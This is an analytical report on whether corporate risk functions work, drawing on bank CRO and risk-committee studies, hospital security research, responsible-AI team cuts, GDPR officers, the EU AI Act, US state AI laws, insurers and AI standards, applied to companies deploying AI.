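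### Strong functions and safer banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk functions of 72 listed American banking groups for each year from 1994 to 2009. An earlier version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), lists the score's components: whether the bank has a chief risk officer (CRO), whether the CRO is among its five best-paid executives, how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's, whether the directors who oversee risk have worked in banking, and how often they meet. Pay is a proxy for the CRO's rank, since a head of trading can easily ignore a risk officer who earns much less.

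The main outcome in Ellul and Yerramilli's study is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 13 days. Banks whose risk functions scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a bank with a stronger risk function in one year had lower tail risk in the next, even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself at other times. The effect was large in the study's 2010 version, which measured tail risk slightly differently. If risk function scores and tail risk both followed a bell curve, a bank that moved from the middle to the top sixth for its risk function would move from the middle to about the safest quarter for tail risk.

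Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences, such as a cautious culture, but not the effect of changes in its appetite for risk. A bank that has just had a scare may sell its riskiest assets and promote its risk officer in the same month, and the promotion would then appear to have caused the sale. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by using changes at similar banks to predict each bank's score, on the theory that banks copy one another for reasons unrelated to their own appetite for risk. But one scare can affect all the similar banks at once. Ellul and Yerramilli think that risk functions and changes in appetite each explain some of the reduction in risk, and that the two effects are very hard to separate.

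Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*, looked at returns and profits instead of risk. The 372 banks they studied lost an average of 38% of their share value between July 2007 and December 2008. Neither having a CRO on the executive board nor having a risk committee made a measurable difference. Among 85 of the larger banks, those whose CRO reported directly to the board did better than the others, and those whose CRO reported to the chief executive did worse.

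They suggest, plausibly, that a chief executive who gains from growth may not want to hear about its dangers. But the first group had only seven banks and the second had six. If one bank's shares did 40 points better than the rest, the average of a group of seven would rise by almost six points. The fullest version of the calculation also uses 26 variables, and some samples have as few as 54 banks.

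Among the larger banks, they found that having a risk committee was associated with worse returns, but each additional committee meeting was associated with better ones. They counted the meetings in 2006, before the crisis began, so the crisis can't have caused some committees to meet more often.

### Why a CRO might increase risk

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. According to a summary by the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were substantially more likely to use over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives, the riskiest kinds of derivatives. In these contracts the other side may fail to pay, or the bank may be unable to get out at a fair price. Banks with a CRO were not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

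Risk managers' own ambitions are part of the explanation. They had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s by helping banks through crises, then lost it in the boom of the 1990s. They responded by promising to raise profits by getting the best possible return for each unit of risk. By the time banks made them chief risk officers, they saw complex derivatives as a good way to do this. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes similar ambitions. Some risk functions sought a voice in key business decisions, and others sought to tie risk measures to performance targets. Either role involves the risk officer in earning money.

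The other part of the explanation is that once a bank had a senior executive for risk, the managers of its trading desks felt less need to police themselves. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin call this "organizational licensing". The same could easily happen with AI. A retailer's customer service manager might stop reading samples of the chatbot's answers when the company appoints a head of responsible AI, even though the new head has no staff to read them.

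The evidence is weaker than the theory. JPMorgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a CRO, and 2008, but the worldwide market also grew more than tenfold. Larger holdings don't necessarily mean larger losses, since a bank can use a swap to cancel out a risk it already has. A bank that plans to expand its derivatives business also has a good reason to appoint a CRO first, and Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at banks with bigger derivatives trading operations. Pernell points out that many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble. She asks whether Canadian CROs had different aims or whether chief executives and investors restrained them.

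### Banks that the law compelled

All those banks chose their own risk functions, so differences in their results may only reflect other differences between the banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by studying the 14 banks that the Dodd–Frank Act forced to add a risk committee and the four that had to appoint a CRO. They compared the change in risk at these banks with the change at the large banks that already had a committee or a CRO when the Act became law.

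Share prices became much less volatile at both groups of banks after the Act. Requiring banks to have risk committees made no measurable difference to volatility. Requiring them to have CROs seemed to increase it, since daily volatility at the four banks ended up higher than expected from the comparison, by about 23% of the typical bank's level.

That last result probably comes from the crisis rather than the CROs. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, it was no longer statistically significant. Banks that already had a CRO were more volatile during the crisis, so their volatility had further to fall afterwards. If their daily volatility fell from 4% to 1.5% while volatility at the compelled banks fell from 3% to 1.5%, both groups would end up equally risky, but the method would produce an estimate that compelled CROs had raised volatility by one percentage point. With only four banks,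 a merger or a bad year at one of them could also distort the average.

The researchers then compared banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold for committees, all with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets. Risk didn't jump or drop at the threshold. They couldn't make the same comparison for CROs because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

Extending the data to 2018 changed little. The researchers' summary, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), covers 120 versions of the calculation, with several measures of risk. Compelled risk functions were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in 83%. The 14% is more than the few percent that chance would produce in each direction, but the 120 versions reuse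 the same few banks, so they are far from 120 separate pieces of evidence.

The design is limited as evidence about AI because it shows only what happened when the law imposed a committee on banks that supervisors already examined, in years when new capital rules and stress tests were pushing every bank to take less risk. A retailer that appoints its first AI risk officer faces none of these pressures, so the officer could make more difference there or could find it easier to do nothing.

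*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found no fall in risk at large banks that set up a risk committee in 2010 or later, which it treats as compelled. Large banks that had set one up earlier had lower tail risk afterwards, though their share prices were more volatile from day to day. The study used data from 2003 to 2018. The gains were clearest where the early committees had more members with risk expertise. Bad loans were lower by 0.25% of assets when half the committee were experts than when none were, compared with an average of 0.5% in 2006 for banks with a committee. The study counts anyone with an MBA as an expert.

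In 2006, 24 of the 61 large banks had voluntarily set up a risk committee. During the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, these banks did no better than the others on almost any measure, and they did worse on return on assets.

Stulz and colleagues argue that many of the banks forced to set up a risk committee had been right not to have one. A bank that mostly lends to local households and small firms can see its main risk in its accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives relies on forecasts such as value at risk, which take time and different skills to check. The argument applies quite well to AI. A retailer with one chatbot for tracking parcels may get nothing from a committee, while a retailer whose AI agents set prices and issue refunds probably has risks that no existing committee understands.

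In 2017 one of the researchers also interviewed 19 chairs of risk committees, 14 of them at banks. The chairs spoke with the CRO without going through the chief executive, and Stulz and colleagues take this as evidence that the committees weren't rubber stamps. But the chairs were describing their own work. They reported spending about half of their meeting time on regulatory issues. Asked how often the committee disagreed with managers about risk policy, they gave an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. The average might be low because good managers brought few bad proposals, or because the committees were passive.

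### What the bank studies can agree on

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Rank and pay of the CRO, directors' experience, meetings | Falls on the worst trading days | Smaller with a stronger function |
| Aebi and colleagues | Whom the CRO reported to | Returns and profits in the crisis | Better if to the board, worse if to the chief executive |
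| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Whether the bank had a CRO | Use of riskier derivatives | Higher with a CRO |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Whether the law compelled a CRO or committee | Volatility and other risk measures | No reliable effect |
| Stulz and colleagues | Whether the bank chose its committee, and its expertise | Tail risk, bad loans, returns | Better on some measures for volunteers only |

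Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Ellul and Yerramilli used the broad definition under which every bank had a CRO by 2008, and they counted every bank as having a committee overseeing risk in every year. Their score therefore can't distinguish banks that have a risk function from banks that don't. By the end of the period, it reflects differences in CRO pay and in how often committees meet. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks with and without a function and mostly ignored its strength. They conclude, roughly, that a title may do nothing by itself while rank and attention do a lot.

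Researchers have studied banks' derivatives using both kinds of measure, whether a bank had a CRO and how strong its risk function was. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found more risky derivatives at banks that had a CRO. In their 2010 version, Ellul and Yerramilli found less derivatives trading during the crisis at banks whose risk function had been strong in 2006. The simplest explanation for the difference is that many CROs of the early 2000s lacked the standing to refuse a trade, or did not want to. Having a CRO does not always prevent large losses. Bank Director pointed out that JPMorgan had both a CRO and a risk committee when it lost about $6 billion on the London Whale's trades.

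The choice of measures doesn't fully explain the lack of a reliable effect. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also tested whether a committee satisfied the Act's standards on independence and quarterly meetings, and this didn't reliably reduce risk either. Compliance may not change how a bank manages risk, since a committee can meet quarterly just to satisfy the rule.

The harder problem is that in every study that found a benefit, the banks had chosen how strong their risk function would be, so a strong function may just be a sign of a careful bank. The study best designed to remove this choice found no effect, but it covered only a few reluctant banks. A cleaner test would follow banks whose CRO left for an unrelated reason, such as illness, and see whether risk rose while the post was empty. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that a strong function helps somewhat, by an unknown amount,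 and that a title alone does very little.

### Measures taken before and after a failure

Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks hit hardest in 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and markets fell sharply, did not strengthen their risk functions any faster than other banks. Risk-function scores rose at banks in general after 1999, but the worst-hit banks' functions remained weaker than other banks' until 2009. Stulz and colleagues similarly found that banks with worse losses in 1998 were no more likely to have a risk committee in 2006. Earlier research by Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz found that the banks that did worst in 1998 were also among the worst performers in 2007 and 2008.

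This counts somewhat against the idea that a company acts after its own incident. Ellul and Yerramilli think a bank's way of doing business is hard to change, and that an aggressive one leads a bank both to take large risks and to neglect its controls. The banks may also have blamed the 1998 crisis on a foreign government and bad luck, which is harder for a company to do after a thief steals its customer list.

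Hospitals allow a more direct comparison of early and late spending, because American law requires them to report breaches of patient data. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) used a hazard model, which estimates how soon an organization is likely to suffer a failure given its past actions. They found that healthcare organizations that invested in security before a breach had lower failure rates than those that invested in response to one, and that their spending was more cost-effective. Early spending helped less when outside pressure had prompted it.

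Kwon and Johnson's result counts against waiting for a breach to show a company where to spend, at least in healthcare. A breach reveals one weakness, and the next attacker may use another. But their comparison probably overstates the benefit of early spending. An organization that buys protection before it has to is likely to train its staff better as well, and one that has already had a breach may have been easier to attack from the start.

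Companies can also buy security software without making it part of daily work. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals, with 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Their statistical model sorted the hospitals into two groups, which they interpret as substantive adopters, who build security into daily work, and symbolic adopters, who install it mainly because others expect them to. The symbolic group tended to be smaller, older and less willing to try new technology. More security software did not by itself reduce breaches. It worked better for substantive adopters, though the benefits took time to appear even for them.

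Nobody observed the hospitals' staff at work, so "symbolic" is an inference from the type of hospital and its breach record. A hospital with poor security may also miss some of its breaches, which would make it look safer than it is. But the hospital results resemble the bank results closely enough to take seriously. In both cases, organizations that chose a safeguard got more from it than organizations pushed into it.

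If that is right, the small amount of extra security hiring that follows a breach probably protects a company less than the same hiring would have a year earlier. Companies may do better by learning from another company's failure, as those whose auditors had seen breaches at other clients seem to have done.

### Whether risk functions last

A risk function can shrink even if it works. ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and found that the median privacy team had fallen from eight people in 2025 to five. Although 43% already considered their privacy budget too small, half expected it to shrink in the next 12 months and 22% expected it to grow.

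The drop in the median from eight to five may exaggerate the change, because different people answer each year and a few more replies from small organizations would lower the median without anybody losing a job. The forecasts of budget cuts don't have this problem, but people who run a department tend to be gloomy about its budget. Even so, privacy should be one of the safer functions, because laws in many countries require companies to protect personal data. The EU's data protection law requires some organizations to have a data protection officer but doesn't set the size of the officer's team, so a company can cut the staff and keep the post.

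Technology firms cut their responsible-AI teams more abruptly. In September 2022 Meta disbanded a team of about two dozen people who studied the possible harms of its products. Twitter eliminated its machine-learning ethics team that November, after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last seven members of its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people in 2020. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to generative AI.

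All three companies were laying off thousands of other people in the same period, so some cuts to these teams were likely anyway. But Microsoft was cutting only about 5% of its staff, and it cut the entire ethics and society team. Competition explains the cuts better than disaster myopia does, because the companies were in a hurry to launch products and the teams' job included raising objections. Disaster myopia sets in during quiet years, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of these cuts, and public worry about AI was growing.

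The record since then is mixed. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023 and more than 400 in a report a year later. Only about a third of the 350 did this work full time, so the two figures are a poor guide to how many people could delay a product. OpenAI set up a team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, and disbanded it in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. In February 2026 it disbanded a smaller team that had worked on explaining the company's mission. Microsoft and OpenAI aren't ordinary companies, because they build AI models, but they had more expertise and money for such teams than almost any retailer will have.

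Silicon Valley Bank shows that a mandatory risk function can lapse even at a large bank under close supervision. According to Banking Dive, the bank, which had $212 billion in assets, had no chief risk officer (CRO) for eight months between April 2022 and January 2023. Interest rates were rising quickly in those months, which cut the value of the bank's bonds, and in March 2023 the bank failed after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Fed's review found that the bank had also changed the assumptions it used to measure interest-rate risk, which made the risk look smaller. The vacancy probably didn't cause the failure, because the bank had bought most of the bonds while it still had a CRO.

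Committees seem to last better than staff. Stulz and colleagues found that 54% of banks with less than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee in 2018, up from about 3% in 2003, although the Act's requirement never applied to them. None of the 19 chairs they interviewed said their board would hand risk back to the audit committee if the law stopped requiring a separate risk committee. Running a committee takes a few directors some days a year, and closing it would look bad. Few outsiders would notice if a company halved its team of validators, which would save several salaries. Companies that set up AI risk functions are therefore likely to keep the committee and the policy for a long time and to lose the testers first.

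Investors do little to keep risk functions from weakening. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk functions earned higher share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in ordinary years, so in most years a head of risk couldn't point to the share price when asking for money. Risk managers in the 1990s justified their funding by offering to help their banks make more profit, which kept their departments in place but made the managers less willing to say no.

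## Laws, insurers and customers that ask for controls before an incident

Shareholders rarely reward a company for a strong risk function in ordinary years, so any pressure to build one before an incident has to come from other outsiders, such as lawmakers, insurers and business customers. The closest precedent is data protection, where the EU gave companies a list of tasks and also required many of them to appoint a data protection officer and protect that officer from interference by management.

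### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires public bodies to appoint a data protection officer. It also requires one at organizations whose core activities involve large-scale, systematic monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records. The regulation sets no general size threshold. A hospital and an advertising network need an officer, but a shop that only keeps its own staff's payroll records doesn't, because payroll isn't its core activity. Germany also requires one at any company where at least 20 people routinely process personal data by computer.

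The company must consult the officer early on anything that involves personal data, provide the resources the job requires and let the officer report directly to top management. It may not tell the officer how to do the work or dismiss them for doing it. Few second-line staff have that much protection. But the officer only advises, monitors and deals with the regulator, and can't veto a project. The officer can also work part-time, and a company may share one with its sister companies or hire a contractor.

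Germany had required company data protection officers since the 1970s, and the European Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance probably helped the law pass, but no corporate disaster prompted its requirement for data protection officers.

Organizations appointed data protection officers quickly once the GDPR required them. French organizations had been able to appoint a voluntary data protection "correspondent" since 2005, and about 5,000 people held that role when the GDPR replaced it. Four months later the French regulator, the CNIL, counted 13,000 data protection officers serving 24,500 organizations. In May 2019 the IAPP estimated that 500,000 organizations across Europe had registered an officer. That estimate extrapolates from national registers, and one officer can serve dozens of organizations, but even half the number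 would be a large response to a law that was a year old. This is good evidence that companies will comply with a mandate without a crisis first. The French figures also support the version of the claim in which the law forces companies to act, since France had far fewer officers after 13 years of voluntary appointments than after four months of compulsion.

All these figures count job titles and don't measure the work officers do. In 2023, 25 European data protection authorities examined how data protection officers worked and received more than 17,000 replies to their questionnaires. Most replies described officers who had adequate knowledge and took no instructions about how to do the job. The authorities also found organizations that had no officer although the law required one, and officers who lacked time or money, had conflicting duties, or never reported to top management. Organizations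 and their officers were describing themselves to their own regulator, so the situation is probably worse than the replies suggest.

Regulators sometimes fine companies whose data protection officers lack independence. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit. In 2022 the Berlin authority fined a company in an e-commerce group €525,000 because its officer was also managing director of two firms that processed the data. An equivalent rule for AI would bar a company from giving oversight to the executive who promotes its AI projects.

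The GDPR already shapes how companies manage AI, since a chatbot that reads customer records processes personal data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey, conducted with McKinsey, that asked organizations which rules and standards influenced their responsible AI decisions in 2025. The GDPR came first at 60%, followed by the EU's AI Act at 43%. But a data protection officer has only a small role when a chatbot invents refund terms without using personal data.

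### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act has no counterpart to the data protection officer. Article 26 requires the deployer of each high-risk system to monitor it, have competent people oversee it, keep six months of logs and suspend the system if it poses a risk. The European Commission's page describes several other duties under the article. Deployers must follow the supplier's instructions and, if they control the system's input data, make sure it is relevant and representative. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Deployers must tell people when a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses makes or supports decisions about them. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the supplier, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

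The duty to report incidents should produce the kind of record that AI failures have lacked. Breach-notification laws gave researchers and rival companies thousands of cases to study, but only because many of the notices became public. Reports of AI incidents to suppliers and authorities may stay private, and deployers can report only the incidents they notice.

These duties create parts of a risk function but do not connect them. The amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* still requires the person who oversees a system to have competence, training and authority. But Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. A retailer could put the head of recruitment in charge of overseeing the software that ranks job applicants, even if that person chose the software and gets a bonus for filling posts quickly. The Article also does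 not protect the overseer from dismissal.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies. That should persuade many to prepare some evidence, though they may struggle to do so. The IAPP notes that most mid-sized companies have policies on how long to keep records, but often can't prove that those policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

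The duties that cover the most companies are the weakest. Article 4 applies to every company that uses AI in its work in the EU, including the retailer with a parcel-tracking chatbot. Until July 2026 it required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development" of literacy. Companies needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An annual online course would probably satisfy the new duty and might help staff notice a bad answer, but it wouldn't make anyone responsible for fixing the chatbot.

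The same regulation changed the timetable, which now runs as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty for all providers and deployers, in its weaker form since July 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 | National authorities' enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on using AI to make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Deployer duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
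| 2 August 2028 | Deployer duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The EU's duties for companies that use AI in hiring and credit scoring were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them by 16 months because the technical standards weren't ready and national authorities weren't in place. Data Protection Report (2026) similarly notes that the authorities' new powers matter only once each country has set up a body to use them.

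The EU published the postponement on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. Companies that had hired and trained people in time gained nothing over rivals that had done nothing, except whatever protection the work itself provided. Politicians had discussed a delay for months, so waiting may have been sensible. Companies that remember this will probably wait longer before preparing for the December 2027 deadline, which weakens one way a law can get companies to build risk functions before an incident.

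Many systems may escape the duties. The Act won't apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption doesn't cover systems intended for public authorities. The date that matters is when the supplier first sold that type and model, even if the deployer bought it later. An employer that buys a hiring tool in 2029 could therefore have no duties under Article 26 if the supplier launched the tool in November 2027 and has left its design alone. Suppliers of AI software tend to replace the underlying model often, which may limit the exemption, but regulators will have to decide which replacements count as significant changes.

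The regulation also added the ban on sexual images, which took effect three days ago, on 2 December. The EU justified the ban by citing the rapid spread of "nudification" apps and the harm they were doing, especially to women. In the same regulation, lawmakers postponed general precautions and moved quickly against a harm that had already appeared, much as the claim predicts companies will.

### State laws in America

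Colorado came closer than the EU to requiring an AI risk function. According to Lords, in *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2024 law required deployers to run a risk management program for any AI that played a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans or housing. The program had to specify its principles, processes and personnel. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact every year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general within 90 days. The law largely exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees that didn't train the system on their own data.

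Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The state first postponed it to June 2026, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), swaps internal governance requirements for "a transparency and consumer rights regime". A company that had spent 2025 building a program for the old law was left with one that no Colorado law required. Companies can therefore benefit from waiting when the law is uncertain, as they can when the technology is.

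The new duties, summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), begin on January 1, 2027. A deployer must tell people when it uses a covered system and keep records for three years. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review. This is a list of tasks, but a company can't do them without knowing which of its systems make such decisions, so some will have to write their first inventory of those systems. The reviews also need a person who can overturn a result.

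*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that the law has no size threshold and covers nonprofits. It includes any tool whose output has more than a trivial influence on the decision, even if a human makes the final choice. Its reach into regulated industries is less clear. Goodwin describes the law as extending to finance and health care, while EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, complains that it exempts many industries likely to use these systems. The state's summary suggests that both are partly right, because the exemptions apply only to the extent that an organization complies with other legal obligations. The law covers a retailer's software for ranking job applicants but normally not its customer service chatbot.

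Enforcement will be slow. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, and until 2030 must first give the company 60 days to fix any problem that can be fixed. The AI developer xAI is challenging the law in court. According to LawFuel, xAI will file a motion within 28 days of the final rules, and the court has paused enforcement until 14 days after it rules on that motion. If the state finishes its rules on December 31 and xAI uses all its time, the pause will last until at least February 11, and the first case is unlikely to come before mid-April. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the lawsuit could also delay the law's start date.

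In a letter accompanying the draft rules, the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise is not binding, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect. Businesses can fairly complain about receiving final rules just before a deadline. But after a postponement and a repeal, another year's delay would give them even more reason to expect that the duties will never take effect.

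California's rules for automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, hold personal data on more than 100,000 consumers or households, or get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Even for those businesses, the rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgment. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a human reviewer counts as involved if they can interpret the output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

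This gives companies an incentive to add human review. A company can avoid the rules by employing a competent reviewer with real power, which would be a substantive measure under almost any definition. It can also try to avoid them by having a junior employee approve 200 rankings an hour. Regulators could tell the two apart by asking how often reviewers change the result.

New York City has the longest experience with a law of this kind, and it isn't encouraging. Since July 2023 the city has enforced a rule that employers who rely on automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test them for bias and must publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. Many of the other employers may not have been breaking the law, since the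 rule covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. This is the rule's weakness, because nobody outside a company can easily tell how much a recruiter relies on a score. A requirement to have a data protection officer is easier to check, both for the company and for a regulator with a register.

### Attempts to override the states

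Congress could remove these state laws before they have much effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules from a budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to block state enforcement (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The next month President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. Neither step overrides a state law. According to GLACIS (2026), a guide by a company that sells AI compliance tools, only Congress or a court can do that, and Colorado's retreat came from its own legislature.

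Two drafts in 2026 went further. A bipartisan House proposal by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes these laws as "related to AI development". If the override covers only development, Colorado's rules for deployers might still apply. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress had passed neither draft by early December.

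The Senate's trade would put new duties on AI firms, while a broad override would remove state laws, including those that bind employers, lenders and landlords. An ordinary company could end up with fewer AI duties than it has now, even as federal control over the most advanced models became much stricter.

### Insurers

An insurer can refuse cover to a company with poor controls, or charge it more, without a new law. It also sees losses at many companies. But insurers' first broad reaction to generative AI was to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry, made new standard clauses available to insurers that want to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property or, for example, defames a competitor in an advertisement. For policies that protect directors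 and professionals, the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that rules out claims about any use of AI, including claims that a company had inadequate AI policies or training. Late in 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission for exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own yet.

These clauses are optional, and an underwriter who wants the business may leave them out. Where they apply, they could encourage companies to build risk functions. After its first incident, the unsure company from the earlier example faces a 10% yearly chance of a $20 million loss. A function that halves this chance costs $500,000 and saves $1 million a year on average. If a policy would pay $15 million of the loss, the company bears only $5 million, and the function saves it $250,000 a year, which is less than the function costs.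 An exclusion puts the whole loss back on the company and makes the function worth buying again. The exclusion only has this effect if someone at the company reads the renewal documents, and a company that underestimates the risk will also underestimate the value of the coverage it has lost.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI, usually after testing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when Armilla tested it and later managed only 85%, the policy could pay. A buyer therefore needs an initial measurement of the tool's performance and continued monitoring, which a deployer without a risk function lacks. Another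 start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. Most of this cover suits AI vendors and large deployers with a system important enough to justify the testing. A regional retailer is more likely to find an AI exclusion in its policy or two new questions about AI on an insurance form.

Cyber insurance gives a longer record of whether such conditions improve controls. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 200 policies filed with American state regulators. Insurers asked applicants about their security, but a company's revenue or assets influenced the price more than any particular control, so companies gained little by improving. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), written for the Royal United Services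 Institute, a British research group, concluded that insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped.

Insurers then lost a great deal of money when ransomware attacks caused a surge in claims around 2020. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices rose 130% in the last quarter of 2021 compared with a year earlier. Many insurers began refusing companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. Insurers sometimes enforced this condition. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, which had said it used this protection and then suffered an attack through a server without it. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

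Insurers can change what companies do, at least where the control is specific and a claims investigator can check it. But they started to insist on such controls only after a shock of their own. They have few AI claims to show them which controls work, and a company can easily give a truthful yes to a question such as "Do you have an AI governance policy?" without doing anything useful. Many companies also don't buy the insurance. Even among Marsh's clients, who are larger than most businesses, only 47% bought cyber cover in 2020, up from 26% in 2016.

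Insurers also deploy AI, and their regulators are ahead of most regulators on AI. In December 2023 the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin that expects insurers to maintain a written program for managing their AI. According to Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, the regulators have been piloting a tool for examining insurers' AI and planned to extend it nationwide in November. The OCC first spread model validation in a similar way, by setting expectations and then having examiners ask about them. Federal bank regulators, by contrast, left generative AI out of SR 26-2.

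### Customers, certificates and standards

Business customers ask for controls through contracts. Before a bank buys a chatbot service, it typically sends the vendor a security questionnaire, and these now often include questions about AI. The bank may ask which model the service uses, whether the model trains on the bank's data, who tests changes, and how soon the vendor will report a failure. A vendor that can't answer may lose the sale, so it has a commercial reason to make someone responsible for AI risk and start an incident log before anything has gone wrong.

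Customer questionnaires reach companies that sell to large or regulated buyers, such as software firms, payroll processors and contract call centers. They miss most companies that sell to the public, because shoppers don't send them. They also test a company's answers more than its controls, since a salesperson can reuse the same paragraph for 50 customers and few buyers have the staff to check it.

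Certificates are supposed to solve that problem. ISO/IEC 42001, published by two international standards bodies in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organization controls its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that the organization meets them, normally for three years with yearly checks. Certification requires more of a risk function than Article 26 does, because it covers a whole management system and not only individual products. But the organization chooses the scope, so a vendor may obtain a certificate for only one product or office. The certificate also doesn't mean that a particular chatbot gives correct answers.

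The other common reference, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, has no certificate. A company can use as much of the framework as it likes and describe itself as aligned with it.

In the survey that Stanford HAI published, 36% of organizations said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their responsible AI decisions in 2025, and 33% named the NIST framework. Only 12% said none of the listed rules and standards had influenced them, down from 17% a year earlier. These figures are high for documents that almost nobody has to follow, but they count any influence, from full certification to a manager reading a summary. About a fifth of organizations also named a US presidential executive order on AI, although Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so some respondents may have ticked names they recognized. The survey offered the two standards as answers for the first time, so it can't show whether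 their influence is growing.

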